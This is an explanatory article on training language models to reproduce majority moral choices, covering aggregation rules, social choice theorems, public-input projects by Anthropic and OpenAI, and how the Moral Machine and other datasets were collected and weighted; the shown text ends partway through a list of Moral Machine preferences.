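# Training language models to follow majority moral preferences

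## What it means to train a model on what most people choose

Some researchers ask many people what they would choose in a set of moral dilemmas, then train a model on the replies. The model should then answer new dilemmas as most of those people would, or reproduce how they split. The work draws on machine ethics (the study of how to build moral judgement into machines), voting theory and, since about 2020, language models. People already ask chatbots moral questions, and a tally of what people chose is at least a basis for the answers that outsiders can inspect.

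In this literature, a moral dilemma is a short description of a situation in which every choice has some moral drawback, followed by a fixed list of options, usually two, which makes the answers countable. In an invented example, a worker discovers that a friend on the same shift has stolen money from the till. Of 100 people asked whether the worker should report the friend, 62 say yes and 38 say no.

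Those hundred records of individual choices are group choice data, though a real dataset covers many dilemmas. "Yes" is the majority answer because more than half of the respondents chose it, and its vote share is 0.62. The hundred respondents are a sample. The population is the wider set of people whose preferences the model should represent, perhaps all adults in a country or all employees of the firm, and the sample may not resemble it.

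### The models and the ways of steering them

A classifier takes in the dilemma and outputs only a probability for each of a fixed set of answers, say 0.7 for yes and 0.3 for no. A language model takes in any text and outputs a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. A chatbot writes by using a program to pick one, add it to the text and repeat the process. If the theft dilemma ends with options labelled A and B, the language model's probabilities for those two letters work much like a classifier's output.

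A language model gets its general ability from pretraining on huge amounts of text. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on new examples, changing its weights, the numbers inside it that determine its output. According to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), pretraining a large commercial model can take up to months, while fine-tuning typically takes minutes to hours. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, reduces the computation further. It leaves the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices whose product adjusts them. For a 4,096 by 4,096 grid of weights, about 16.8 million numbers, two added matrices of 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096 hold only 65,536 numbers in total.

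Developers can also use human choices indirectly. They train a reward model on human comparisons ("this answer is better than that one") so that it can score any answer, then train a language model to give answers that score well. Prompting steers a model through the text it receives, without changing its weights. For instance, the developer can write above the dilemma that the answer should be the one most Canadians would give.

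### Three different aims

Suppose a developer wants a model that "follows" the hundred records. "Follows" could mean at least three things, and a model that does well in one sense can do badly in another.

The developer might want the model to give the majority answer every time. The model then outputs "yes" to the theft dilemma whenever anyone asks, and it would do the same if the split had been 51 to 49 or 95 to 5. With more than two options, there may be no majority answer. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026), which uses survey questions from the game show Family Feud, has an example where the most common answer, "magazines", came from only 49 of 100 respondents, while 43 answered "newspapers".

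Or the developer might want the model to give each answer as often as people do, so that "yes" comes out about 62 times in 100. If P(y | x) is the share of people who give answer y to dilemma x, and Q(y | x) is the probability that the model outputs y, the developer wants Q to be as close to P as possible. Language models don't do this by default. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) sampled repeated answers from 25 models on situations with two possible actions. Where people split about evenly, many of the models picked the same action almost every time, so their shares were nearly 50 percentage points away from the human ones, about the largest gap possible on an even split.

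The last possibility is to predict what one particular person will say. If the developer knows nothing about her, the best guess is "yes", which is right 62 times in 100. A model that reproduces the split perfectly does nine points worse, because it matches a randomly chosen respondent with probability 0.62 × 0.62 + 0.38 × 0.38, or about 0.53. Doing better than 62 requires information about the person, such as how she answered other dilemmas. In *When Proxy Agents Disagree, Do Humans Mirror?*, Deng, Wang and colleagues first train one model, GroupNet, on the choices of a whole group to capture "mainstream moral preferences", and then adapt a copy of it to each participant.

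The same records can serve all of these aims, and a good deal depends on how the developer feeds them in. If she first boils the hundred records down to a single example with the label "yes", training pushes the probability of "yes" towards 1. If she feeds in all hundred, 62 examples pull one way and 38 the other. Write p for the model's probability of "yes". The usual training loss, averaged over the records, is then

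−0.62 log p − 0.38 log(1 − p),

and it is smallest at exactly p = 0.62. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) makes the same point in general terms: a model that fits crowd judgements well, and generalises, should yield roughly the spread of judgements that a poll of the same population would.

A model that has learned p = 0.62 can still give the majority answer every time if the developer has it choose the most probable option (greedy decoding) instead of sampling in proportion to the probabilities. But once training has pushed p to 1, no output setting can recover the 38% minority. This is a fair reason to keep the individual votes in the data, even if people currently want only the majority answer.

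### A short history

An early large-scale attempt dealt with self-driving cars. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) used the choices of about 1.3 million visitors to the Moral Machine website to build a system that votes on what a car should do in an unavoidable crash. The dilemmas were lists of features, such as the number and age of the victims. Work on language models brought in dilemmas written in ordinary prose. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a set of more than 130,000 examples for testing whether a model can predict widespread moral judgements. ETHICS excluded scenarios on which annotators disagreed, so the theft dilemma would probably not have been included. A year later, *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) presented Delphi, a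 language model trained on 1.7 million crowd judgements of everyday situations.

The studies of 2025 and 2026 have returned to questions that divide people, and several fine-tune models on recorded choices. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) used LoRA to fine-tune four open language models on people's choices between two patients who need the same kidney, while Deng and colleagues worked with everyday yes-or-no dilemmas and a much smaller text model. Dickerson and colleagues want a model to represent the range of defensible judgements in a population, including indecision, and not only the most common verdict. General-purpose chatbots have also improved a great deal since 2021, so prompting one is now a much stronger alternative to training a specialised model.

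### Describing a preference and acting on it

A model can learn from group choice data that most of these people think the worker should report the friend. That is a claim about people, and the hundred records can show whether it is true. But "Report the friend" is advice, and somebody has to decide that the model should output it.

Jiang and colleagues classify Delphi as descriptive. They say that they built it on claims like "people think abandoning babies is bad" rather than "abandoning babies is bad". They also note that what people accept can differ from what is right, since smoking in enclosed rooms was once normal in much of the world. Some critics replied that a system which reduces popular opinion to a verdict can't avoid prescribing. In response, Jiang and colleagues compare Delphi to the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll whose organisers report what people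 in each country believe without endorsing it. In the journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), they likewise release the crowd judgements "without necessarily endorsing" them.

The comparison to a survey works for the dataset but less well for the model. A survey reports percentages and names the country they come from, while Delphi's output for "killing a bear" is just "it's wrong", with no indication that this is what people think or which people think it. *A Word on Machine Ethics* concludes that one can't reasonably expect such a model to do more than mimic the population behind its data.

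The Moral Machine's creators set it up to study how people judge. Noothigattu and colleagues openly went further, and their voting system started from the realisation that its data could serve "not just to understand people, but also to automate decisions". They limited the vote to cases where every technical solution has failed and the law doesn't settle the matter.

The distinction also shows up in measurements of language models. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) had three open models answer World Values Survey questions as a typical member of a given country would, and recorded each answer in two forms. The model wrote a percentage for every option, and the researchers separately read off the probabilities of the option letters, which determine the model's output under greedy decoding. The written percentages were closer to the real survey results, with average scores of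 0.84 to 0.88 against 0.77 to 0.80 for the letter probabilities, where 1 is a perfect match. But on 37% of the questions, the option with the highest written percentage was not the one the model would have output. A model could write "62% yes" about the theft dilemma and then answer "no". However, the questions covered opinions of all kinds, and both forms were attempts to simulate a country, so the 37% figure doesn't measure how far a model's answers depart from public opinion when it isn't asked to imitate anyone.

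*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) comes nearer to that, and its scenarios are similar to the theft case. In each one, someone witnesses a fraud, a burglary or an assault, and the culprit is anyone from a stranger to a family member. Six models released in 2024 and 2025 answered three questions about each scenario: is it right to report it, do people report it, and do you report it? For the first question, the median share of "yes" answers was above 0.9 for every model. For the second, it was much lower, and it fell as the relationship between the culprit and the witness became closer. The answers to "do you report it?" were close to the answers about what is right and far from the models' predictions of what people do.

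The paper treats this as a worrying inconsistency, which seems too quick. Many users would prefer a model that does what it has judged to be right over one that copies what people do when a friend is in trouble, and the paper itself doesn't take the forecasts as ground truth about people. The result does show how much depends on the question respondents were asked. The invented dilemma asks whether the worker *should* report the friend. If it had asked the same hundred people whether they *would*, the 62 could easily have been 45, and a model trained on those records would have learned "no" as the majority answer. Neither number is wrong, but one describes what people think is right and the other what they say they would do, and a developer who wants to base a model's conduct on one of them needs to know which she has.

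In most of these experiments, acting also means only picking A or B in writing. A test with fixed options doesn't show whether a fine-tuned model that picks "report" would also send the email to the manager if it were running as an agent with access to the firm's accounts.

### The order of the work

Building such a model involves a series of decisions, and each one limits what the later ones can achieve. The developer first has to decide whether 62 people out of 100 should settle the matter for a machine at all. The next decisions are whom to ask, how to word the questions, and how many answers to collect. The developer then needs an aggregation rule, the procedure that turns many people's choices into one target for the model. This rule determines whether the other 38 people's answers stay in the data. The developer should choose the measure of success before training starts, because a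 model that always outputs "yes" can score well on one measure and poorly on another, and it is tempting to report the flattering one afterwards. Training a classifier or fine-tuning a language model makes sense only after these decisions. The final step is to compare the trained model with prompting alone, since a well-written prompt that does just as well would have made the training unnecessary.

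## Deciding whether majority choice is a defensible target

A developer who knows that 62 of 100 people think the worker should report the friend still needs a reason to train a model to give that advice. Defenders of majority choice usually argue that counting everyone's vote equally is fair, that large groups tend to be right, or that companies should not impose their own values on the public. Each argument has some force but depends on premises that often don't hold for moral questions.

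### Fairness between voters

The fairness argument starts from the thought that nobody's moral opinion should count for more than anyone else's. In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May showed that, for a choice between exactly two options, this thought and a few others like it lead to majority rule and nothing else. May set four conditions for a voting rule:

- It gives a result, either one of the options or a tie, for every possible pattern of votes.
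- It ignores who cast which vote, so if two people swap votes, nothing changes (anonymity).
- It treats the options alike, so if everyone switches sides, the result switches too (neutrality).
- If an option is winning or tied and one voter moves towards it, that option wins (positive responsiveness).

May's theorem is that simple majority rule is the only rule that meets all four conditions. Giving the shop's manager two votes violates anonymity. Requiring a two-thirds vote before the model may answer "report" violates neutrality, and declaring a tie unless everybody agrees violates positive responsiveness.

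Neutrality is the condition most open to doubt here. There is no reason to favour either of two logo colours before people vote, but there is often a reason to favour one moral option over another. One may break a promise, for example, or be impossible to undo. Many legal systems require more than a bare majority of jurors to convict, on the view that punishing an innocent person is worse than letting a guilty one go. A developer could likewise require more than 51% support before a model recommends something that will put somebody out of work. Anonymity is also open to doubt. The hundred respondents have nothing to lose from the vote, while the friend and the owner of the till do, and a respondent who barely leans towards "yes" counts as much as one for whom loyalty to friends is a matter of conscience.

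The theorem also applies only to choices between two options. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra, 2023) gives an example with three possible model outputs, A, B and C. Of the voters, 30% rank them A, B, C; 45% rank them B, C, A; and 25% rank them C, A, B. If the developer counts only first choices, B wins with 45%. If she instead drops C, which has the fewest first choices, and transfers its votes to A, those voters' second choice, A wins by 55% to 45%. (Mishra's text swaps the two winners, apparently by mistake.) In pairwise comparisons, 55% prefer A to B, 75% prefer B to C and 70% prefer C to A, so whichever output the model gives, a majority would prefer another.

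Mishra connects this to a result by the economist Kenneth Arrow. Arrow proved that if a rule always produces a consistent ranking of three or more options, respects unanimous preferences, and ranks any two options only by how people rank those two, it must make one voter a dictator. So when there are three or more options, a developer can't say she merely did what the majority wanted, because her choice of aggregation rule helped determine the result. Mishra suggests that developers publish the rule they use.

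Keeping to two options doesn't fully escape the problem, because somebody has to pick the two. In the theft dilemma, many of the 62 and many of the 38 might have preferred to give the friend a day to put the money back. May's theorem guarantees fair treatment only of the options on the list, and a third option that most people would have preferred may have been left out.

### Whether majorities tend to be right

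The French mathematician Condorcet published the classic argument for majority choice in 1785. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them correct. Each voter has the same probability of picking the correct one, which is above one half, and the votes are independent, so one person's mistake doesn't make anyone else's more likely. Condorcet's jury theorem is that the majority in a group of three or more voters (an odd number, to avoid ties) is then more likely to be right than a single voter, and that its chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows.

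With three voters who are each right 60% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, because any of the three could be the one who is wrong. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time. For n voters the general formula is

P(majority right) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k above n/2,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k voters are right. With 101 voters at 60% each, it gives about 98%. But the effect reverses when p is below one half. At 40% each, three voters produce a correct majority only 35.2% of the time and 101 voters about 2% of the time, so a bigger sample makes things worse.

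There is no agreed answer key for testing whether p is above or below one half on moral questions. The closest substitutes are cases where nearly everybody now accepts that an earlier view was wrong. In many societies, for example, most free people once accepted slavery. On that question p was below one half, and polling more of them would only have made the wrong answer look more secure. On most everyday questions, such as whether to return a lost wallet, p is probably well above one half, but a developer can't tell from the votes which kind of question she is dealing with.

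The assumption that people's errors are independent is even less plausible. Suppose people are right 70% of the time on four-fifths of dilemmas, but only 20% of the time on the remaining fifth, where a prejudice shared across their society misleads them. Their average is still 60% (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2). A majority of 101 such people will be right on nearly all the ordinary dilemmas and wrong on nearly all those the prejudice affects. That makes it right about 80% of the time, compared with 98% if their errors were independent, and asking a million people wouldn't improve on the 80%.

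In the theft dilemma, confidence in the majority answer depends heavily on assuming that respondents voted independently. If each of the hundred respondents voted independently with a 60% chance of being right, and the two answers were equally plausible beforehand, the split of 62 to 38 would put the odds that "yes" is correct at (0.6/0.4)²⁴, or about 17,000 to 1. Hardly anyone would be that sure from a survey. The respondents probably learned about loyalty and theft from similar parents, schools and films, so their votes provide far less evidence than a hundred independent votes would.

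Later versions of the jury theorem relax some of these assumptions. In a large group, voters can differ in competence as long as their average chance of being right is above one half, and mild dependence between votes makes the majority only somewhat less reliable. But in every version, the majority is still wrong when most voters share an error. Majority agreement is therefore some evidence of what is right, and it is better evidence when the people who agree have very different backgrounds. If moral questions have no correct answers, as some philosophers think, the theorem doesn't apply to them, and the case for majority choice has to rest on fairness or legitimacy.

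### Legitimacy

Some set of values will shape a chatbot's answers whatever its developer does. *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's short account of an experiment with public input, describes these values as "primarily set by a small number of AI developers". OpenAI began its own exercise in 2025 by stating that no single person or institution should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone. There is also an argument from legitimacy, that engineers have no special authority on moral questions, whereas a vote among the people affected would have some. The research paper on Anthropic's experiment, also titled *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024), takes up the philosopher Iason Gabriel's related idea that people who disagree about principles may still accept the ones chosen if the process gave nobody an arbitrary advantage.

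A survey may not supply the authority that engineers lack to choose a model's moral values. Elections get their authority partly from a defined electorate, a period of public argument beforehand, and the voters' power to remove the winners later. None of these exist when a company recruits a thousand paid respondents to answer questions it wrote, and most users will never hear that the survey took place. The choice of population also matters, because a user in Nairobi has little reason to defer to a vote among Americans.

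The best reply is that, if the choice is between a few dozen employees and a thousand strangers from many walks of life, the strangers have at least as good a claim to decide. This is a fair argument for giving the public a say, but there are many ways to do that without letting a 62% majority settle each dilemma.

### Common judgement and correct judgement

Noothigattu and colleagues, including Ariel Procaccia, built a voting system from the Moral Machine data. In 2017 a journalist asked Procaccia whom the system would kill in a series of crashes. According to The Outline's *What would the average human do?*, it would run over one person rather than two, a criminal rather than a non-criminal, and a homeless person rather than someone with a home.

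James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told The Outline that training on crowd judgements makes an AI "ethical or unethical in the same way that large numbers of people are". Procaccia answered that democracy has flaws but works overall. That answer seems to overlook that working democracies don't put everything to a vote. Germany's guidelines for self-driving cars, issued the same year, forbid cars from basing decisions about people's safety on age, gender or disability, the kind of features the Moral Machine system used.

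Procaccia could have given a better answer by pointing out that people who object to the verdict on the homeless man are also relying on a common judgement, that having a home doesn't make someone's life worth more. Most Moral Machine visitors would probably agree with that if asked in general terms. Moral philosophers have no independent list of right answers either, and they too test their theories against judgements that many people share. So public judgement is still useful despite the gap between what most people choose and what is right, but somebody has to check a tally of choices on particular cases against the general principles the same people hold.

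### Rights

A majority can also be wrong by deciding something that isn't its business. In the economist Amartya Sen's standard example, a person who wants her own walls pink should have them pink, even if most of the community would like them white. Setting a higher bar, such as near-unanimity, doesn't remove the problem, because Sen proved that even unanimity can conflict with rights.

Two men, one prudish and one not, have a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the other man enjoy it. The other man's first choice is to have the prude read it, his second is to read it himself, and his last is for nobody to read it. If each man decides only whether he reads the book himself, the prude won't read it and the other man will, although both would have preferred the prude to read it. So a rule that always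 respects both men's private choices will sometimes produce a result that everyone likes less than another possible one.

Mishra concludes from this that any model trained democratically on human feedback will be misaligned with every user in some respect, and recommends narrower models for particular groups. This conclusion goes further than the theorem, which shows only that conflicts arise for some combinations of preferences, typically ones where people care about each other's private lives. A developer can avoid many of these conflicts by leaving private matters to the individual user.

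The usual answer to the wider objection is to protect rights first and put only the remaining questions to a vote, much as Noothigattu and colleagues confined their vote to cases that the law doesn't settle. Someone then has to write the list of rights, which again raises the question of the developer's authority. But she can take the list from constitutions and human rights treaties, which have much more democratic legitimacy than any survey she could run.

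### Quick answers and considered ones

Respondents often spend under a minute on a dilemma and may answer differently when asked again. More thought can also shift their answers in a particular direction. Someone who says the worker should report the friend might change her mind after hearing that the friend was stealing to pay for insulin, but researchers can't tell from her answer to a two-line dilemma whether she would. People also judge differently when they are involved themselves. The Outline reports earlier research by Iyad Rahwan, the Moral Machine's creator, in which most people approved of self-driving cars that sacrifice their passengers to save others but preferred not to ride in one.

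Voters don't always think hard either, and few people conclude that their votes shouldn't count. A developer can also give respondents more time, arguments from both sides and the chance to talk to each other. But people who have spent a weekend discussing loyalty and theft no longer answer like the population they came from, so a model trained on their answers will be worse at matching what most people would say. The developer has to decide whether the model should represent the views people hold now or the views they would hold after reflection. The argument from legitimacy favours the first, and the concern about getting things right favours the second.

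### Majority answers that contradict one another

Even when every respondent is thoughtful and consistent, the majority answers may not be. Suppose three people all agree that the worker should report the friend if, and only if, the theft did serious harm and a private talk wouldn't put things right. They disagree about the facts of the case:

| | Did the theft do serious harm? | Would a private talk fail? | Should the worker report the friend? |
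|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes | yes | yes |
| Ben | yes | no | no |
| Chloe | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each person's views are consistent, but a model that learned the three majority views would answer that the harm was serious, that a talk would fail, that the worker should report exactly when both are true, and that the worker shouldn't report. A user who asked for the model's reasons would get good reasons to report. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that no procedure, majority voting included, can always produce answers that are both complete and consistent if it accepts any consistent set of individual views, treats all people alike and treats all linked questions alike.

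The developer can train only on the final verdicts, so that the model advises "don't report", but the votes don't provide reasons for that advice. She can instead derive the advice from the majority's view on each of the two factual questions, but this gives "report", which two of the three people reject.

A model that reproduces vote shares avoids the contradiction, which appears only when the developer rounds each share to a yes or no. Shares of 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3 are compatible because two-thirds of people can accept each premise while only a third accept both. When every respondent is consistent, their vote shares always fit together as probabilities.

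### Rivals to the majority answer

The majority answer is easiest to defend when a question really has two options, neither option violates anyone's rights, and little harm follows if most people are wrong. Many moral questions people ask chatbots don't meet these conditions. Several groups of philosophers and computer scientists would take public judgement into account without treating it as final.

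In *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice*, Julian Savulescu, Christopher Gyngell and Guy Kahane (2021) build on reflective equilibrium, a method associated with the philosopher John Rawls. A person using it goes back and forth between her judgements about cases and her general principles, revising either until they fit together. Savulescu and his colleagues apply a similar process to policy, with data on public attitudes as one input alongside competing ethical theories, and use the Moral Machine results as their test case. The preference for saving more lives fits several theories, but a preference for running over the homeless fits hardly any, so policymakers may disregard it. They argue that public attitudes should count for more where reasonable people disagree than where ethicists largely agree. This approach answers Grimmelmann's objection well, but people have to do the balancing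 case by case, and two competent committees could reach different conclusions. That makes it hard to produce the thousands of labelled examples that training needs.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences are the wrong target altogether. It proposes that an AI system should follow norms suited to its social role, negotiated by the people it affects. Professions already work this way. A doctor, for example, keeps a patient's secrets even if most of the neighbours would like to hear them. In the theft dilemma, a confidential adviser might properly keep the secret while a tool that audits the shop's accounts might properly report the theft, even though the same 62% favour reporting in both cases. The proposal can explain this difference and a tally of preferences can't, but it is less help for a general-purpose chatbot,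 whose role nobody has settled. If the people negotiating the chatbot's norms can't agree, they may well resort to a majority vote.

#### The moral graph

*OpenAI x DFT*, a post in the Meaning Alignment Institute's newsletter, describes another project, which changes the question that people vote on. With a grant from OpenAI, the institute recruited 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation, and gave them contentious questions that a user might ask ChatGPT, including one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. A chatbot interviewed each participant about how ChatGPT should respond, and tried to get past slogans to the underlying value. For instance, someone who wanted the girl to talk to a religious leader might care about her having wise mentors. The chatbot then wrote the value on a card, which the participant could edit.

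Participants next read short stories, written by a language model, about a person who used to act on one value and now acts on another. They then said whether that person had become wiser. If most said yes and few thought the opposite, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second, and these values and arrows form the moral graph. For example, participants broadly judged that, when advising a parent, it is wiser to ignite a child's curiosity than to impose discipline. Of 71 possible arrows with enough votes, the researchers dropped only two because people disagreed about the direction. They also report that 75% of participants gained substantial respect for people across the political divide.

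This is more agreement than one would expect on such topics, and some of it may come from the study's design. Each story describes a change of values that somebody has already made, which encourages the reader to see the change as progress. Values such as "help her think it through" are also vaguer than verdicts, so two people can accept the same value while disagreeing about what the girl should do. Meaningalignment notes that participants had rated only the process, since nobody had yet used a model trained on the graph, and predicts that satisfaction will fall once the graph has consequences that some people dislike.

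#### Collective consent

More recently, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) asked in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* which options a society should find acceptable, instead of looking for a single winner. The result can be all of the options, some or none. Each person reports how much they like each option and which ones they consent to. An option can fail because too few people consent to it, because it places a disproportionate burden on a minority, or because a clearly better option is available.

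The protection for minorities is the most original part. A count of approvals can't distinguish scattered, mild disapproval from the strong objection of a united group, so Dong and colleagues give such groups a veto in proportion to their size. A group S of the n voters can block an option c if nobody in S consents to c and if the share of all options that everyone in S prefers to c is greater than 1 − |S|/n. Suppose a chatbot could respond to the theft question in ten different ways, and the 38 dissenters all rank those responses in the same order. If none of them consents to any of their three least favourite responses, they can block all three, whatever the other 62 people want, because they prefer at least seven of the ten responses to each one, which is more than the required 62%.

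With only two options, however, a minority has no veto. A group that dislikes one of two options prefers half of the options to it, and one half exceeds 1 − |S|/n only if the group is a majority. So on the two-option dilemmas that make up most datasets, this method protects the 38 no better than an ordinary vote. If people consent to both options, the method may accept both. Otherwise, a developer who wants to protect minorities has to offer respondents more than two options.

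### What developers do with public input

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, ran the experiment that Huang and colleagues describe. They recruited 1,002 US adults, representative by age, gender, income and region, and excluded people who had never heard of generative AI. Participants used Polis, a website for online deliberation, to vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on possible rules for a chatbot and to propose their own. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements. Participants added 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes, and 275 statements remained after moderation. The moderators removed "The AI should report illegal activity", for example, because the model had no means of reporting anything.

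The researchers deliberately avoided simple majority rule. Polis sorted participants by their voting patterns into two opinion groups, A and B, and each statement s received a score called group-aware consensus:

GAC(s) = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B).

If 95% of one group and 40% of an equally large group agree with a statement, it has a comfortable majority overall but scores only 0.38. The researchers set the cut-off at 0.723 so that the public's rules would contain 95 separate ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own. A statement with equal support in both groups needed about 85% to be included. "The worker should report the friend", with 62% support, could not have been included, because a statement's score can't be higher than its support in the less favourable group.

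Huang and colleagues then trained one model on the public's rules and another on Anthropic's. The two did equally well on tests of language, mathematics and helpfulness, but the model with the public's rules showed less social bias on all nine dimensions tested. On contentious topics, it tended to recast the matter in positive terms rather than refuse. The experiment shows that public input can shape a working model. It is weaker evidence that the model does what those 1,002 people wanted, because Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its rules.

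OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compares people's preferences with the company's Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, each read between 5 and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible responses to each and explained their ranking. A language model ranked the same responses according to the Spec, and people agreed with its ranking about 80% of the time. This figure probably overstates their agreement with the Spec somewhat because, as OpenAI acknowledges, the ranking model had already learned from data on human preferences, which may have influenced how it interpreted the rules.

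Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers and, separately, a language model turned these disagreements into proposed changes, which OpenAI's internal reviewers accepted or rejected. One accepted change clarified that the model may write political content for a broad audience whatever the topic or politician, according to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025). LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) lists two popular requests that OpenAI didn't adopt. Many participants wanted more political content tailored to particular groups, which OpenAI rejected because of the risk of mass individual targeting. Many also wanted erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI postponed until it had better safeguards.

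OpenAI's decision to overrule participants on political targeting is a good test of the arguments above. A participant who ranks four replies to one prompt can see whether each is helpful, but not what happens when a million campaign messages go out at once. OpenAI acknowledges that people judged each case in isolation, without weighing principles against each other. That is a respectable reason to overrule them, but a company that simply disliked the result would say the same, and OpenAI didn't take its final proposals back to the participants to ask whether more context would have changed their minds.

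Neither company's current document makes majority vote the test for moral questions. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, organises the Spec around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, as Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports. Under the heading of care, OpenAI wants models to follow relevant social and professional norms, which is closer to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' position than to counting votes. The company has still invited the public to say where they disagree with the new balance, according to Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026), and in March 2026 *Our approach to the Model Spec* listed collective alignment among the feedback methods in which OpenAI was investing.

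In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its earlier list of principles with *Claude's Constitution*, a long document, written mostly by Askell and Carlsmith, that explains the values the company hopes its model Claude will have. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) mentions feedback from various experts and earlier Claude models, but no public vote. The company does interview users on a large scale, and nearly 81,000 took part in interviews about their hopes and fears for AI, according to Anthropic's *Societal Impacts*. In *Claude's Constitution and the trap of corporate AI ethics*, Belshaw asks why a private company should get to make such decisions alone, and quotes the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, who says the document "lacks a traditional source of legitimacy".

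The constitution does appeal to people's judgement, but differently. *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, on the blog thezvi, quotes a passage in which Anthropic hopes that Claude will be an ethical agent whom many people across ethical traditions would recognise as sensible and open-minded. A reply to the theft question could pass that test with most of the 62 and most of the 38, for example by helping the worker think through what to say to the friend first. That reply would match neither side's recorded answer, and a model trained on those hundred votes could not have learned it from them.

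## Collecting the choices: whom to ask, what to ask and how many answers are needed

A developer can collect the hundred answers to the theft dilemma from visitors to a website, workers paid by the task, members of an online forum, or a sample chosen to resemble a whole country's population.

### Whom to ask

Website visitors are the cheapest source. In June 2016, researchers at MIT launched the Moral Machine, a website that presents dilemmas involving self-driving cars. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports that by December 2017, about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories had made 39.61 million choices. Recruiting representative samples in that many countries would have been nearly impossible. But the visitors had selected themselves. Of the roughly 586,000 who gave demographic details, only 27% were women, and most were men in their twenties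 or thirties who had been to college.

Forums offer choices that people have already made for their own reasons. *Scruples* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2020) gathered 32,766 anecdotes from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did, or are thinking of doing, and ask whether they are in the wrong. Other members reply that the poster is wrong, the other person is, everybody is or nobody is, or say they need more information. The dataset holds 626,714 of these judgements. In a sample, 54.4% blamed the other person and 29.8% blamed the poster. The cases are real and varied, but readers hear only one side, choose which stories to answer, and can see earlier verdicts before giving their own. Reddit accounts also don't state the user's age or country, so nobody can tell which population the judgements represent.

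Researchers have more control when they pay crowd workers on sites such as Prolific and Mechanical Turk. Lourie and colleagues used paid workers for a second dataset of 10,000 pairs of actions, with at least five workers picking the less ethical action in each pair. In one pair, all five thought it worse to tell a mother and grandmother to keep a toddler quiet in the library than to put parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs. The workers were first screened with a program that scores reliability by how well each person agrees with the others. This screening catches people who click at random, but on moral questions it may also remove people who sincerely hold minority views.

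A representative sample costs the most. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), the polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, matching each country's population on age, gender, education and region. The same project released Community Alignment, a separate dataset of 233,319 comparisons that people in those five countries made between chatbot replies. Its samples are balanced on age, gender and ethnicity but may not match each country's real proportions. It covers everyday chatbot requests rather than moral dilemmas, so it is more useful here as an example of how to collect data than as a source of data on moral preferences.

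### What weighting can repair

When a sample is skewed, the developer can count some answers more than others. The usual method, post-stratification, gives each person a weight equal to their group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample.

Suppose that 73 of the hundred respondents to the theft dilemma are men and 27 are women, roughly the Moral Machine's proportions, in a population that is half men and half women. Of the 62 "yes" votes, 51 come from men and 11 from women. Weighting the answers to match the population makes each man's vote count 0.50/0.73, or about 0.68, and each woman's 0.50/0.27, or about 1.85. The share for "yes" falls from 62% to about 55%. Weighting also makes the result less precise, because half the total weight now rests on only 27 people. By a standard approximation, these hundred weighted answers are about as precise as 79 unweighted ones.

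Awad and colleagues weighted their American respondents' answers using census figures on gender, age, income and education. Every preference kept its direction and order except one of the weakest, between passengers and pedestrians. This suggests that imbalances in those four characteristics had little effect on the results. But weighting works only if people who visited the site answered like similar people who didn't, such as women who visited and women who didn't. Weighting by census figures can't correct for interest in self-driving cars, which the census doesn't measure. Awad and colleagues accept that their sample probably resembles the internet-connected, tech-savvy public, and they advise policymakers not to treat it as definitive.

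Groups with very few respondents are a further problem. If two people over 70 represent 15% of the population, either of them can move the result by 7.5 percentage points by changing their mind. If a sample contains nobody from a group, there are no answers from that group to weight.

### The Moral Machine's dilemmas

In each Moral Machine dilemma, the brakes fail and the car can either stay on course or swerve. Each outcome kills one group and spares another, with up to five characters on each side from a cast of 20 that includes a baby, a doctor, a criminal and a cat. The researchers wanted to measure nine preferences:

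- humans over pets
- more lives over fewer
- the young over the old
- people crossing legally over jaywalkers
- people of higher social status over those of lower status
- the fit over the less fit
- women over men
- pedestrians over passengers
- staying on course over swerving

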